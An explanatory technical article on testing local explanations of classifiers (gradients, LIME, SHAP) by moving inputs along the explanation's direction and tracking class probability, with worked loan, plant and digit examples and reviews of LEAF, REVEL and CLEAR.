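# Judging a local explanation by moving the input along it and tracking the class probability

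## Local explanations as directions, and how the test works

A classifier is a computer model that assigns inputs to classes, such as loan applicants to "will repay" or "will default", or photographs to species of bird. Most modern classifiers combine their inputs in ways too complicated for a person to follow, so researchers have built methods that explain one decision at a time. Such an explanation is called local, while a global explanation describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Many local explanations consist of one signed number per input feature, and together these numbers form a direction. Moving the input in that direction raises the features with positive numbers and lowers those with negative numbers, each in proportion to the size of its number.

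A simple way to test a local explanation is to move the input in steps along the direction it gives and record the classifier's probability for the class at each step. If the explanation describes the model correctly, the probability should rise. It is less clear what the resulting curve shows, because it may be evidence about the explanation or may mainly reflect the model's own shape. It may also be evidence of very little once the moved input no longer resembles real data.

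The test is meant to measure fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls the same property "faithfulness" and proves that three established measures of it can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. By their account, each measure attributes a claim to the explanation and then checks the model against it. In this test, the claim is that the class probability rises as the input moves in the direction given by the explanation's signed numbers.

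### Logits and class probabilities

Take an invented classifier that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay. It has two features, income x₁ and debt x₂, both in standard deviations from the average applicant. It first computes an unbounded score, the logit:

z(x) = 1.6x₁ − 1.2x₂

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns the logit into the class probability p(x). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, large positive logits give probabilities close to 1, and large negative logits give probabilities close to 0. An applicant at x = (0.5, 1.0), with income half a standard deviation above average and debt one standard deviation above average, has a logit of −0.4 and a class probability of 0.401.

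A classifier with many classes computes one logit z_k for each class k and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k), where c is the class of interest. The probabilities add up to 1, so each depends on all the logits.

### Two explanations with a signed number per feature

The gradient of the class probability, ∇p(x), gives the rate at which p changes as each feature increases with the others held fixed. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) named this gradient the explanation vector in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, and the term now fits any local explanation read as a direction. For the loan model, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the coefficients of the logit, which for this applicant is 0.240 × (1.6, −1.2) = (0.384, −0.288). More income raises the predicted chance of repayment, more debt lowers it, and income has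 the larger effect per standard deviation.

Gradients require a differentiable model. Surrogate methods avoid this requirement by fitting a simple model, usually linear, that imitates the complex one near a single input. The best-known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME creates many altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each to get its class probability, and fits a linear model to the results by weighted least squares, giving the copies closest to the original the most weight. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues, illustrates the output with a young woman from the Titanic's passenger list, for whom sex and age account for most of the predicted chance of survival.

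If the surrogate works on raw feature values, its weights resemble an estimated gradient. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) uses them as one for decision trees, which have no useful gradient. The method samples random points around an input, fits a weighted linear model to the tree's class probabilities, and moves the input along the fitted coefficients to raise the probability of a target class.

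A tester who reads LIME's default weights for tabular data as directions can move the input the wrong way. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the standard software divides each continuous feature into bins, four by default, so a weight describes the effect of the input being in its bin, not of increasing the feature. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis, shows that for a linear model each weight is the model's slope for that feature multiplied by a factor that depends on the bin. The factor is negative for the lowest bin. An applicant with a very low income therefore gets a negative weight for income, because having a low income counts against repayment. A tester who took the minus sign to mean "lower the income" would reduce the predicted chance of repayment. Some other implementations skip the binning.

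### The rate of change along a direction

To compare explanations of different lengths, the tester divides each by its own length. This leaves u, a direction of length 1. The directional derivative is the rate at which p changes as the input sets off along u:

lim (t → 0) [p(x + tu) − p(x)] / t = u·∇p(x)

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The result equals the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between u and the gradient. It is largest when u points along the gradient itself, zero at a right angle to it, and negative beyond that. For a short distance t the derivative gives a forecast, the first-order approximation:

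p(x + tu) ≈ p(x) + t u·∇p(x)

At the example applicant, the gradient has length 0.481 and u is (0.8, −0.6). A move of 0.1 along u should therefore raise the probability by about 0.048, from 0.401 to 0.449. The model's actual output after the move is 0.450.

### The procedure

1. Choose the class whose probability to follow, and keep to it even if another class overtakes it on the way.
2. Compute the explanation at the input x and scale it to length 1. An explanation made up entirely of zeros has no direction, and the test cannot start.
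3. Choose a step size h and a number of steps n. Their product is the path length.
4. Move the input to x + hu, x + 2hu and so on up to x + nhu. Do the same backwards, along −u, and along several random directions of length 1.
5. Run the classifier at each position and record the class probability. The recorded sequence is the probability path.
6. Plot the probability against the distance from x.
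7. Judge the explanation by the curve.

For the loan applicant, with the gradient as the explanation and a step size of 0.5, four steps forward and two back give these readings:

| Distance t | Income | Debt | Logit | Class probability | First-order forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.3 | 1.6 | −2.4 | 0.083 | −0.079 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | −1.4 | 0.198 | 0.161 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
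| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.642 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.832 | 0.882 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.931 | 1.122 |
| 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.2 | 3.6 | 0.973 | 1.362 |

The forecast is good for one step, noticeably off after two, and impossible after three, because it exceeds 1, the maximum probability. How far the forecast holds depends on local linearity, which means that a model's score changes at a nearly constant rate within some distance of the input. A claim of local linearity has to specify the score, the distance, and how much variation still counts as "nearly" constant. The loan model's logit rises by exactly 1.0 at every step, so it is linear at any distance, but the probability computed from it is close to linear only near the applicant. Any smooth model is locally linear in a small enough neighbourhood, so the informative quantity is the size of that neighbourhood.

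If the explanation is faithful, the probability should rise along u, fall along −u, and change more than it does along a random direction. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) base their evaluation on the same expectation in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*. They turn a phrase such as "orange mottled plumage" into a direction inside an image classifier, move the image's internal representation both ways along it, and treat larger changes of the expected sign as evidence of greater faithfulness.

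A rising curve alone is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, though. Suppose a faulty explanation of the loan decision gets the sign of debt wrong and points along (0.8, 0.6), towards more income and more debt. The probability still rises, from 0.401 to 0.540 over a distance of 1, because the extra income raises it more than the extra debt lowers it. The correct direction reaches 0.832 over the same distance, so the fault is visible only when the two curves are compared.

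Random directions are a weak baseline in high dimensions, because an explanation needs only a modest resemblance to the gradient to beat them. In a space of d features, a direction drawn uniformly at random typically has a cosine with the gradient of about 1/√d in absolute value. With 100 features, such a direction changes the probability at roughly a tenth of the maximum rate.

The results also depend on how the random directions are drawn. Evenly drawn directions would lower the score about half the time, but the random baseline of Yamauchi and colleagues lowered the class logit in 83% of cases on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The phrases chosen by their method lowered it in only 3.7% of cases. A good part of that gap results from how the method selects phrases, because it uses their directional derivative, the same quantity that determines these percentages.

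### Four choices the procedure leaves open

The procedure does not fix the step size. In the table, the forecast matches the result almost perfectly for a single step of 0.5 but looks absurd for a single step of 2.0. Yamauchi and colleagues use steps that are small fractions of the length of the vector they are moving, so as not to push it too far from typical data. This convention is sensible, but the tester still has to choose the fraction.

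The tester must also decide whether to keep the original direction or recompute it. A fixed-direction path uses the explanation from the starting point at every step, as in the procedure above. A recomputed-direction path uses a new explanation at each position. The two paths are the same for the loan model because its gradient points the same way everywhere. If the gradient's direction varies with the input, the paths can end in quite different places, and the recomputed path depends on the later explanations as well as the original one.

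Next there is the score, probability or logit. Shanklin and colleagues allow either in their definition of a model's score. With a single sigmoid the two gradients are parallel, so the choice affects the plotted curve and not the direction. Softmax is less forgiving. The gradient of a softmax probability is

∇p_c = p_c Σ_k p_k (∇z_c − ∇z_k)

which sets the logit of class c against the logit of every rival. A move that raises z_c may raise a rival's logit faster, and then the class probability falls although the logit has gone up. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives a formula of the same form for Grad-CAM, a method that draws heatmaps over images, and notes that most such methods nonetheless work from logits.

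Logits have another weakness. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels, but if that amount varies with the input, it changes each logit's gradient. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by adding to every logit a term that depends on one corner of the network's last pooling layer. The network's predictions and probability heatmaps stay the same, but its logit heatmaps are badly distorted. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also argues for probabilities, because training usually sets targets for them, so anyone who treats the logits as the real output should train on logits too. Logits are still attractive in practice because they don't flatten out as the probability approaches 0 or 1, whereas the probability itself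 does.

Finally, the direction depends on the space in which the input moves and on the units of that space. If the loan model recorded debt in half standard deviations, the same applicant would have a debt of 2.0 and a coefficient of −0.6. Following the gradient would then reduce debt by only a quarter as much per unit of income, measured in the old units, even though the model's predictions would be the same. Some features don't allow small steps. The Titanic passenger's sex, for example, is recorded as one of two codes, and a value a third of the way between them doesn't describe any passenger. Pixels can change in small steps, but the result may be an off-data input, an artificial image unlike anything in the training set. Yamauchi and colleagues instead move the classifier's internal representation of the image, where one direction can stand for plumage or shape. However, a position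 along such a path need not correspond to any image.

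## The 2010 digit experiment and two ways to read it

In the paper that introduced the term "explanation vector", Baehrens and colleagues changed pictures of handwritten digits step by step along these vectors, trying to turn each 2 into an 8 and each 8 into a 2. Only some digits changed class. The failures may be evidence against the explanations, but they may also reflect the shape of the model or how the vectors were estimated.

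### Three definitions of the explanation vector

Most methods of the time ranked features for a whole dataset, but Baehrens and colleagues wanted to explain single decisions. They illustrated the difference with a classifier that separates points inside a triangle from the points around it. Both coordinates matter equally across the dataset. For a single point, both matter near the triangle's long side, but near either of the other two sides the decision depends almost entirely on one coordinate.

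Their first definition is theoretical. It concerns the Bayes classifier, an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of every class at every input and always picks the most probable one. The explanation vector at an input x₀ is the gradient of the probability that x₀ belongs to some other class than the assigned one:

ζ(x₀) = ∇P(Y ≠ g*(x₀) | X = x), taken at x = x₀

Y is the true class, and g*(x₀) is the class the Bayes classifier assigns to x₀. The vector points away from the assigned class, so raising a feature with a positive entry makes that class less probable.

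The second definition covers trained two-class models that output a class probability p. The explanation vector is ∇p(x₀), the gradient used for the loan applicant, which points towards higher values of p. Baehrens and colleagues applied this definition to Gaussian process classifiers, which output class probabilities directly and have an exact formula for the gradient.

A third definition deals with classifiers that output no probability, such as the support vector machine. This kind of classifier compares an input with stored training examples, adds up the weighted similarities into a score, and assigns a class according to the score's sign. The slope of the score is an unreliable guide, because the score drifts back towards zero far from the training data and its slope there can point towards the wrong class. Baehrens and colleagues therefore built an imitator, a Parzen window classifier,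 and took the gradient of that. The imitator gives each training example x_i a weight that shrinks with its distance from the input x:

k(x − x_i) ∝ exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ²)

The imitator's probability for a class is the share of the total weight held by the examples that the original machine puts in that class. The window width σ controls how fast the weights shrink, and it was set to the value at which the imitator's labels differed least from the machine's.

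For an input z, the third definition takes the gradient of the imitator's probability for every class except the one the machine assigned. The published formula is long, but it rearranges to

ζ̂(z) = p̂_own · p̂_other · (m_other − m_own) / σ²

The two probabilities are the imitator's estimates for the assigned class and for the rest. The vectors m_own and m_other are averages of the training examples in each group, weighted by their closeness to z. For a picture of a 2, the explanation vector is therefore the weighted average 8 minus the weighted average 2, multiplied by a positive number.

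### Turning twos into eights

The pictures came from the USPS collection of handwritten digits. Each has 16 × 16 pixels, which the classifier takes as a list of 256 numbers. Baehrens and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 47 twos and 53 eights, and it classified all of them correctly. On a test set of 48 twos and 52 eights, its error rate was 5%. The imitator, with a window width of 10.2505, labeled 2% of the test digits differently from the machine, which Baehrens and colleagues considered a good fit.

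They then took correctly classified digits from both sets, computed the explanation vector for each, and moved each digit along its vector towards the other class to produce a row of artificial digits. A footnote adds that they used steps of equal size and that, for simplicity, they kept the direction fixed.

The clearest successes were among the training twos. In one example, the line of the 2 coincided with part of an 8, and the explanation vector consisted of the missing strokes. The authors write that adding those strokes makes the picture count as an 8. Other twos also had to lose some black pixels to count as an 8. One supposed 2 was really a dash included by mistake, but its vector still marked sensible parts to add and remove.

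Some training eights never became twos. Baehrens and colleagues guessed that these lay "inside the cloud of 'eights'". On the test set, the vectors were fainter, several twos did not lead directly to eights, and again some eights never reached the twos. The vectors for the eights mostly erased black pixels and added some black in the lower part of the picture. Baehrens and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people can use explanation vectors to see how to edit a digit to change its label.

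The evidence for that conclusion is a set of pictures with comments. The paper gives no count of the digits that changed class, no step size and no path length. It does not state whether the artificial digits were judged by eye or classified by the machine. It also gives no class probability for any artificial digit, so the experiment has paths through input space but no probability paths. The appendix does not supply them. It contains arrow plots for two-dimensional toy data, which show how the vectors respond to different kernels, outliers, curved class boundaries and window widths. Without a probability curve, readers cannot tell whether a digit that failed to reach the other class had stalled or its probability was still rising when the row of pictures ended.

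### Probability curves for two brain scans

*ACAT*, a later paper on medical images by Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), does plot the probability. They studied a classifier that detects stroke lesions in brain scans. They moved the scans in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a list of numbers, called a code, and rebuilds the image from that code. One method they examined was latent shift, which Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2021. It computes the gradient of the class probability once, at the original code, and moves the code in a straight line along it.

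Fontanella and colleagues applied it to two scans with a lesion probability close to 1, trying to lower the probability. They started with a tiny multiple of the gradient, doubled it at each attempt, and plotted the lesion probability against the multiple. The lowest probability was 0.51 for one scan and 0.46 for the other. Their own method, which recomputes the direction as it goes and penalises distance from the original code, brought both below 0.2 within 20 updates.

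With a threshold of 0.5, the second scan changed class and the first did not, although their lowest probabilities differ by only 0.05. Judged by labels alone, which are the most the digit experiment could have yielded, one path would count as a success and the other as a failure, but the curves show that both got about halfway. These two scans can't show how often this happens, because Fontanella and colleagues picked them to illustrate failures of latent shift.

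### If an explanation is a claim about moving the input

In their conclusion, Baehrens and colleagues say that explanation vectors characterise how to move a data point to change its predicted label. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review of explanation methods, describes local gradients in the same way. On this reading, an 8 that is moved along its vector but never classified as a 2 is a counterexample, even if the vector was the correct gradient at the start, because the user was told the label would change and it did not.

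It is reasonable to hold explanations to this standard because people who ask for them usually want to know about changes of some size. A loan applicant who hears that lower debt would help is thinking of paying off a real sum and wants to know whether that would change the decision. The digit experiment is about what distinguishes a 2 from an 8. The eights lie some distance from any 2, so an explanation that holds only for invisible changes to the picture does not answer that question.

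Accuracy at the input itself is also too easy to achieve. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an "explanation" that only repeats the model's output. It depends on the model and the input and is never wrong, but the user learns nothing from it. A probability path can at least show that an explanation is wrong, because the tester compares the explanation with outputs that were not used to make it.

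Yamauchi and colleagues adopt a milder version of this view, in which an explanation passes if a small step along its direction raises the class logit strongly. It can pass even if the curve flattens later, so the 2010 paths that failed to reach the other class would not be enough to reject the explanations. Anyone who uses a stalled path as evidence against an explanation has to assume that the explanation also applied where the path stalled.

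### If a gradient is a claim about a single point

The opposing argument starts from the definition of a derivative, which is a limit as the distance goes to zero. Take an invented classifier that predicts whether a plant will survive from the extra water it gets, x litres a week, with the logit

z(x) = −1 + x − x²/2

Without extra water, the survival probability is 0.269. The slope of the logit at that point is 1, so the gradient correctly favours more water. One extra litre raises the probability to its maximum of 0.378. Two litres bring it back to 0.269, and three lower it to 0.076. The path stays well below 0.5 even though the gradient contains no error, because the model's probability rises and then falls as water is added.

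On this reading, a stalled path is information about the model. Baehrens and colleagues take this position when they discuss their method's limits, writing that an explanation vector computed directly from the model's own gradient follows the model "precisely by definition". They reason the same way in the appendix, where a single outlier in the training data distorts the arrows around it. The gradients there may misrepresent which features matter in reality, but Baehrens and colleagues attribute this to the model, which is wrong around the outlier. Their guess about the eights that stalled also concerns the area around the digit and does not suggest that the vectors were wrong.

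Günther and colleagues argue mathematically that a gradient implies little about other inputs. They start with all the functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows about it, and keep those that match its output at the explained input. Then they discard the functions with a different explanation at that input. They call the explanation informative if discarding them makes the set strictly less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

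The gradient passes easily for linear functions, because the output and the gradient at one point determine the whole function. It fails if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, and even if the model must stay within a tiny distance of a straight line but may have steep wiggles. The proof for the wiggly functions takes the function that best fits a set of random labels and changes it only in a small neighbourhood of the explained input, to give it the required gradient there. Its values at the labelled points stay the same, so it fits them as well as before. Knowing the gradient therefore rules out no pattern of behaviour elsewhere, even quite close to the input.

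If the gradient implies nothing about the moved input, neither a stalled path nor a steady rise in the class probability can confirm or refute it. Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations of complex models are meaningless for purposes such as auditing unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. Their result is a worst case, though, because the set of all differentiable functions includes many that no training procedure would produce. Gradients do become informative once the model's slopes and curvature are small enough.

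A bound on curvature also turns the gradient into a claim about a definite distance. Suppose the slope of the logit along the path changes by at most M per unit of distance. If the path follows the gradient of the logit, then

z(x + tu) ≥ z(x) + t‖∇z(x)‖ − Mt²/2

The logit therefore stays above its starting value until t = 2‖∇z(x)‖/M. If it falls below that value sooner, the gradient or the bound must be wrong, but a later fall is no reason to blame the gradient. For the plant, the slope and M are both 1, and the logit returns to its starting value at exactly two litres.

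Explanations do not always come with such a distance. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that local linear models sometimes lack a stated region in which they are accurate, which makes it unclear when they apply to another input. The 2010 paper has the same ambiguity, because its definitions concern a single point but its conclusion is about moving inputs until their labels change. The digits that never changed class are evidence against the conclusion as a general rule, but not against the definitions.

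### A third suspect, the imitator

The phrase "precisely by definition" applies only to gradients taken from the model itself. The digit vectors came from the imitator, so a path could also fail because the imitator's gradient differed from the model's.

Baehrens and colleagues built the imitator from the training images, using the labels that the machine assigned to them. The machine made no mistakes on those images, so its labels matched the true ones and gave the imitator little information about the machine. Any other classifier with a perfect training score would have led to the same imitator, and to the same explanation vector for every digit on which the two classifiers agreed. Baehrens and colleagues accept that, in general, two classifiers that agree on all labels have identical estimated explanations. They also point out that the machine could label any number of additional examples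 for the imitator, but in this experiment they used only the training points.

The 2% disagreement offers limited reassurance because it covers only labels on real digits. Two classifiers can agree on almost every label while their probabilities rise in different directions, and the paths led to artificial digits, which the 2% figure does not include.

The appendix shows how much the window width matters, using a support vector machine trained on two-dimensional toy data. A width of 0.00069 best reproduced the machine's labels and gave usable vectors at the class boundaries, but it gave zero vectors in the interior of each class. The authors thought a width of 0.1 was more useful in practice because it also gave interior points vectors towards the other class, although it matched the machine less closely. At a width of 1.0, only two directions remained, and some vectors pointed the wrong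 way. The rearranged formula explains why there were only two directions. In a very wide window, all training examples have nearly equal weight, so m_own and m_other become plain class averages and every member of a class gets the same direction.

A tester could tell the possible causes apart by running both the support vector machine and its imitator on each artificial digit. If the imitator's probability for the other class rose past 0.5 while the machine kept its original label, the imitator would be the cause. If the imitator's probability stalled, the vector would still be its correct gradient at the starting digit, and the stall would come from the shape of the imitator's probability function. Baehrens and colleagues report neither set of outputs. They mention an alternative, Platt's 1999 method of fitting a sigmoid to the machine's score. This would have given them a direction without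 an imitator, though that direction could be wrong far from the training data.

### The check against known toxic substructures

In their other main evaluation, Baehrens and colleagues used the model's own gradient. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict the result of the Ames test, a laboratory test for substances that cause mutations. They then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 other compounds. They described each compound by 142 counts, one for each type of molecular substructure.

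The vectors largely agreed with established chemistry. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had mostly positive entries, and all five known to counteract them had mostly negative ones. In a ranking of the 142 features by average gradient, the nine harmful substructures had a mean rank of 19 and the five protective ones had a mean rank of 138. The tenth harmful substructure, which ranked 81st, occurred in very few compounds. Epoxides, a group of ring-shaped substructures, usually make a compound mutagenic but are known not to do so in steroids, where their entries were almost all just below zero.

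This check involves no imitator that could complicate the result, but it also doesn't move inputs along a path. It compares the gradient's signs and ranks with chemical knowledge, so agreement requires both that the model learned the chemistry and that the gradient reflects the model. The paper also states that adding a harmful substructure to a compound will increase its predicted probability of being mutagenic. Substructures are counted in whole numbers, so the smallest possible change is one, and a gradient does not guarantee an effect over that distance. Testing the claim would require adding one to the count and running the classifier again, which the paper does not report.

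## Surrogate models and attributions put to the test

A gradient gives a rate of change but not the distance over which that rate holds. A linear surrogate model has an intercept as well as a slope for each feature, so it predicts a class probability for any input and, therefore, how far the input must move before the class changes. A tester can check that prediction by running the classifier at the predicted crossing point.

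### The predicted crossing point

Write the surrogate as g(x) = w₀ + w·x, where w is the list of slopes. The nearest point at which it predicts 0.5 lies straight along w:

x′ = x + (0.5 − g(x)) w / ‖w‖²

The distance to that point is |0.5 − g(x)| / ‖w‖. Take the loan model again, with its logit of 1.6x₁ − 1.2x₂, and an applicant whose income is 0.3 standard deviations below average and whose debt is 1.6 above. The classifier puts the chance of repayment at 0.083. Suppose a surrogate fitted around this applicant is

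g(x) = 0.45 + 0.20x₁ − 0.15x₂

The surrogate predicts 0.15 for the applicant, which is 0.35 below the crossing at 0.5. Its slopes have a combined length of 0.25, so the predicted crossing is 0.35/0.25 = 1.4 away, at an income of 0.82 and a debt of 0.76. The classifier's probability at that point is 0.599, having already reached 0.5 at a distance of 1.2.

The exact gradient does much worse. A straight line from 0.083 with that slope reaches 0.5 at a distance of 2.73, where the classifier's probability is already 0.955. The gradient points in the same direction as the surrogate and is correct at the applicant, but the probability climbs more steeply on the way to 0.5, so the line gets there too late. A straight line through the logit would have found the crossing exactly. A miss can thus come from a wrong direction, a wrong slope, or the bend of the sigmoid, and a single reading is not enough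 to tell which.

### Prescriptivity in LEAF and REVEL

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, turned this comparison into a score called prescriptivity. It is part of LEAF, their software for evaluating local linear explanations. With f for the classifier's probability and y′ for the probability at the class boundary, usually 0.5, the score is

prescriptivity = max(0, 1 − |f(x′) − g(x′)| / C), with C = max(y′, 1 − y′)

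A score of 1 means that the classifier's boundary is where the surrogate predicts it. Overshooting and undershooting count equally. The loan surrogate scores 0.80 and the straight line along the exact gradient scores 0.09, so a low score doesn't prove that an explanation has the wrong local slope.

The paper defines x′ as the nearest crossing point, but its printed formula changes each feature by (0.5 − g(x))/wᵢ, which is the change needed for that feature alone to bring the surrogate's prediction to 0.5. Applying the formula to income and debt together would lead to a point where the surrogate predicts 0.85.

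In the paper's main illustration, a neural network gives a fictional patient, a 49-year-old woman who smokes, a heart-risk score of 0.81. The explanation comes from SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a jointly earned payoff. Changing three features according to the explanation, including lowering systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, reduces the score to about 0.49. Amparore and colleagues chose this patient because her score was high, and they warn that flipping the prediction would not make her healthier.

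Their wider comparison used LIME and SHAP on four tabular datasets and six kinds of classifier, with 100 inputs each. On the drug consumption data, explanations were reliably prescriptive only for linear and logistic classifiers, though SHAP's were moderately so for random forests. Neither method's explanations scored well for nearest-neighbour classifiers, neural networks or support vector machines. The linear and logistic classifiers were also the least accurate, at 58% and 59%, compared with 83% to 93% for the three kinds that scored poorly. The scores depended heavily on the classifier even though the same two methods produced all the explanations, which supports the view that the test mainly shows the model's shape.

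A surrogate that agrees with the classifier near the input may not agree with it at the crossing, and vice versa. For one person in the drug data, SHAP's surrogate matched the classifier much less closely than LIME's on artificial inputs nearby (LEAF local fidelity of 0.375 against 0.762), but had higher prescriptivity.

Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, object that LEAF's score uses only one output. With more than two classes, a class's probability can fall to 0.5 and still be the highest, so reaching that value need not change the decision. They add that if features can only be present or absent, the nearest crossing point may not be a possible input. Both points are sound. They also doubt that a score of 0 always means total disagreement, but it does for a classifier that outputs probabilities,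 because C is the largest possible gap between f(x′) and y′.

Their replacement compares the full lists of class probabilities:

prescriptivity = 1 − ‖f(x + h) − g(x + h)‖ / C

Here C is the distance between two lists that each give all the probability to a different class. To find the move h, they remove features one at a time, starting with those that count most in favour of the predicted class, until the surrogate predicts another class. The score can be high even if the classifier does not change class. If the surrogate gives two classes probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and the classifier gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the score is 0.98 although their predicted labels differ.

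In experiments on four image datasets, Sevillano-García and colleagues removed features rather than moving the input along a direction. They cut each picture into square patches and removed a patch by painting it grey. Finer patches lowered LIME's prescriptivity, while the width of its sampling made little difference. A version of SHAP that used only lightly altered pictures did noticeably worse than LIME. They compared their formula with LEAF's only in theory, so the experiments do not show how often the choice between the two would change a verdict.

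### CLEAR measures the miss as a distance

White and Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, compare distances instead of probabilities. Their method, CLEAR, changes one feature by regular amounts, keeps the others constant, and runs the classifier until the class changes. This amounts to a fixed-direction path along a single feature. CLEAR then fits a regression around the input, uses it to estimate the same change, and reports

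counterfactual fidelity error = |estimated change − actual change|

For one person in a diabetes dataset, a neural network gave a probability of 0.69. The regression estimated the boundary at a glucose change of −0.512, and the search found it at −0.557, so the error was 0.045. The loan surrogate's errors are larger. It predicts that income alone would have to rise by 1.75, when the correct figure is 1.5, and that debt alone would have to fall by 2.33, when the correct figure is 2.0. White and Garcez count an estimate as faithful if its error is below 0.25, so the surrogate, with errors of 0.25 and 0.33, fails on both features despite its LEAF score of 0.80.

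The table gives the percentage of faithful estimates in their experiments, each with 100 test inputs and 20 repetitions.

| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR, with boundary points added to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris (flowers) | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

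The last column is partly circular, because the regression was fitted to data that included the boundary points it has to estimate. The middle column is fairer, although CLEAR could also use squared terms and products of features. White and Garcez report that CLEAR still clearly beat LIME without them. They turned off LIME's bins and tried several sampling widths, and they concede that LIME was not designed for this task.

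A surrogate can score well on ordinary measures of fit and still fail in this way. On the credit data, LIME's surrogates assigned over 94% of test inputs to the right class and had an average adjusted R² of about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect fit, but only 12% of their estimated crossings were close enough to the actual ones to count as faithful. In one run of CLEAR on the income data, the R² was 0.97, but only 59% of the estimates were faithful.

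### Sampling width decides what the direction means

A surrogate's slopes summarise the classifier over the region its training samples come from. In the earlier invented example, a plant's survival probability rises with the first litre of extra water and falls after that. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced amounts between zero and one litre slopes upwards. Between zero and two litres it is flat, and between zero and four it slopes downwards. Each line is the best fit for its range, but for a plant that gets no extra water, following the first line would mean adding water and following the last would mean giving less.

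Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, found that default LIME tends to reflect the classifier's overall behaviour more than its behaviour near the input. This is because LIME draws samples from across the whole dataset, and giving nearby samples more weight does not fully correct for that. On artificial data shaped like two crescents, LIME's lines for three scattered inputs had similar slopes, even though the classifier's boundary ran in a different direction near each. For one input, the line sloped up where the nearest boundary sloped down.

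Their alternative searches outwards from the input until it finds the closest boundary, then fits the surrogate to samples around that point. They scored how well each surrogate reproduced the classifier's labels near the input, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On credit data, default LIME averaged 0.67, LIME with a narrower weighting 0.70, and the boundary-centred surrogate 0.85. On data from tennis matches, the figures in the same order were 0.85, 0.83 and 0.98.

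The boundary-centred direction is a good guide to crossing the nearest boundary, but it doesn't estimate the gradient at the input. The class probability may stay flat at first along this direction and rise only near the boundary. A tester who scored the first small step, as one would for a gradient, could therefore fail a surrogate that correctly points towards the boundary.

Reducing LIME's width does not turn its explanation into a gradient either. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest's decision about a wine. When they reduced the width from the default 0.75 to 0.1, the explanation contained only zeros. LIME generates its samples without regard to the width, so at 0.1 nearly all the weight fell on the wine itself and the regression could not estimate a slope.

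The variant s-LIME draws its samples at distances that match the width. As the width shrinks, its slopes approach the gradient for smooth models but approach zero for decision trees and random forests, because these are flat almost everywhere and change in jumps. To get a usable direction from a tree, a tester has to choose a width that spans some of the jumps, and the direction depends on that choice.

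No single width suits every input. For three inputs to the same deep network, the surrogate fitted best at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. For a small neural network on diabetes data, s-LIME had an R² of 0.97 and LIME 0.72, each at its best average width. This comparison may overstate s-LIME's advantage, because each surrogate is scored on its own neighbourhood and a smooth model is closer to linear in a smaller one. Tests on logistic models whose important features are known give better evidence. On criminal-justice data, s-LIME recovered an average of 100% of these features and LIME 52%.

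In their 2025 survey of LIME's variants, Knab and colleagues distinguish failures of locality, where the samples miss the local boundary, from failures of fidelity, where the surrogate doesn't match the model. The two are linked, but fidelity can also fail because a linear surrogate is too simple or the features are badly chosen. New samples would not fix a probability path that failed for those reasons. The survey also lists instability, meaning that repeated runs on one input can give different explanations. A path along one LIME explanation therefore tests only one run, and a tester needs several to judge the method.

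### Attributions that are shares of a difference

A surrogate's slopes at least form a direction, whatever the width. Shapley values and integrated gradients come in the same format, one signed number per feature, but they answer another question. They divide up the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at a baseline, such as the average applicant or a black image. Integrated gradients compute each feature's share by averaging its slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplying by the distance the feature has moved:

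IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ between b and x

A Shapley value averages the change in output when a feature's actual value replaces its baseline value, over all combinations of the other features.

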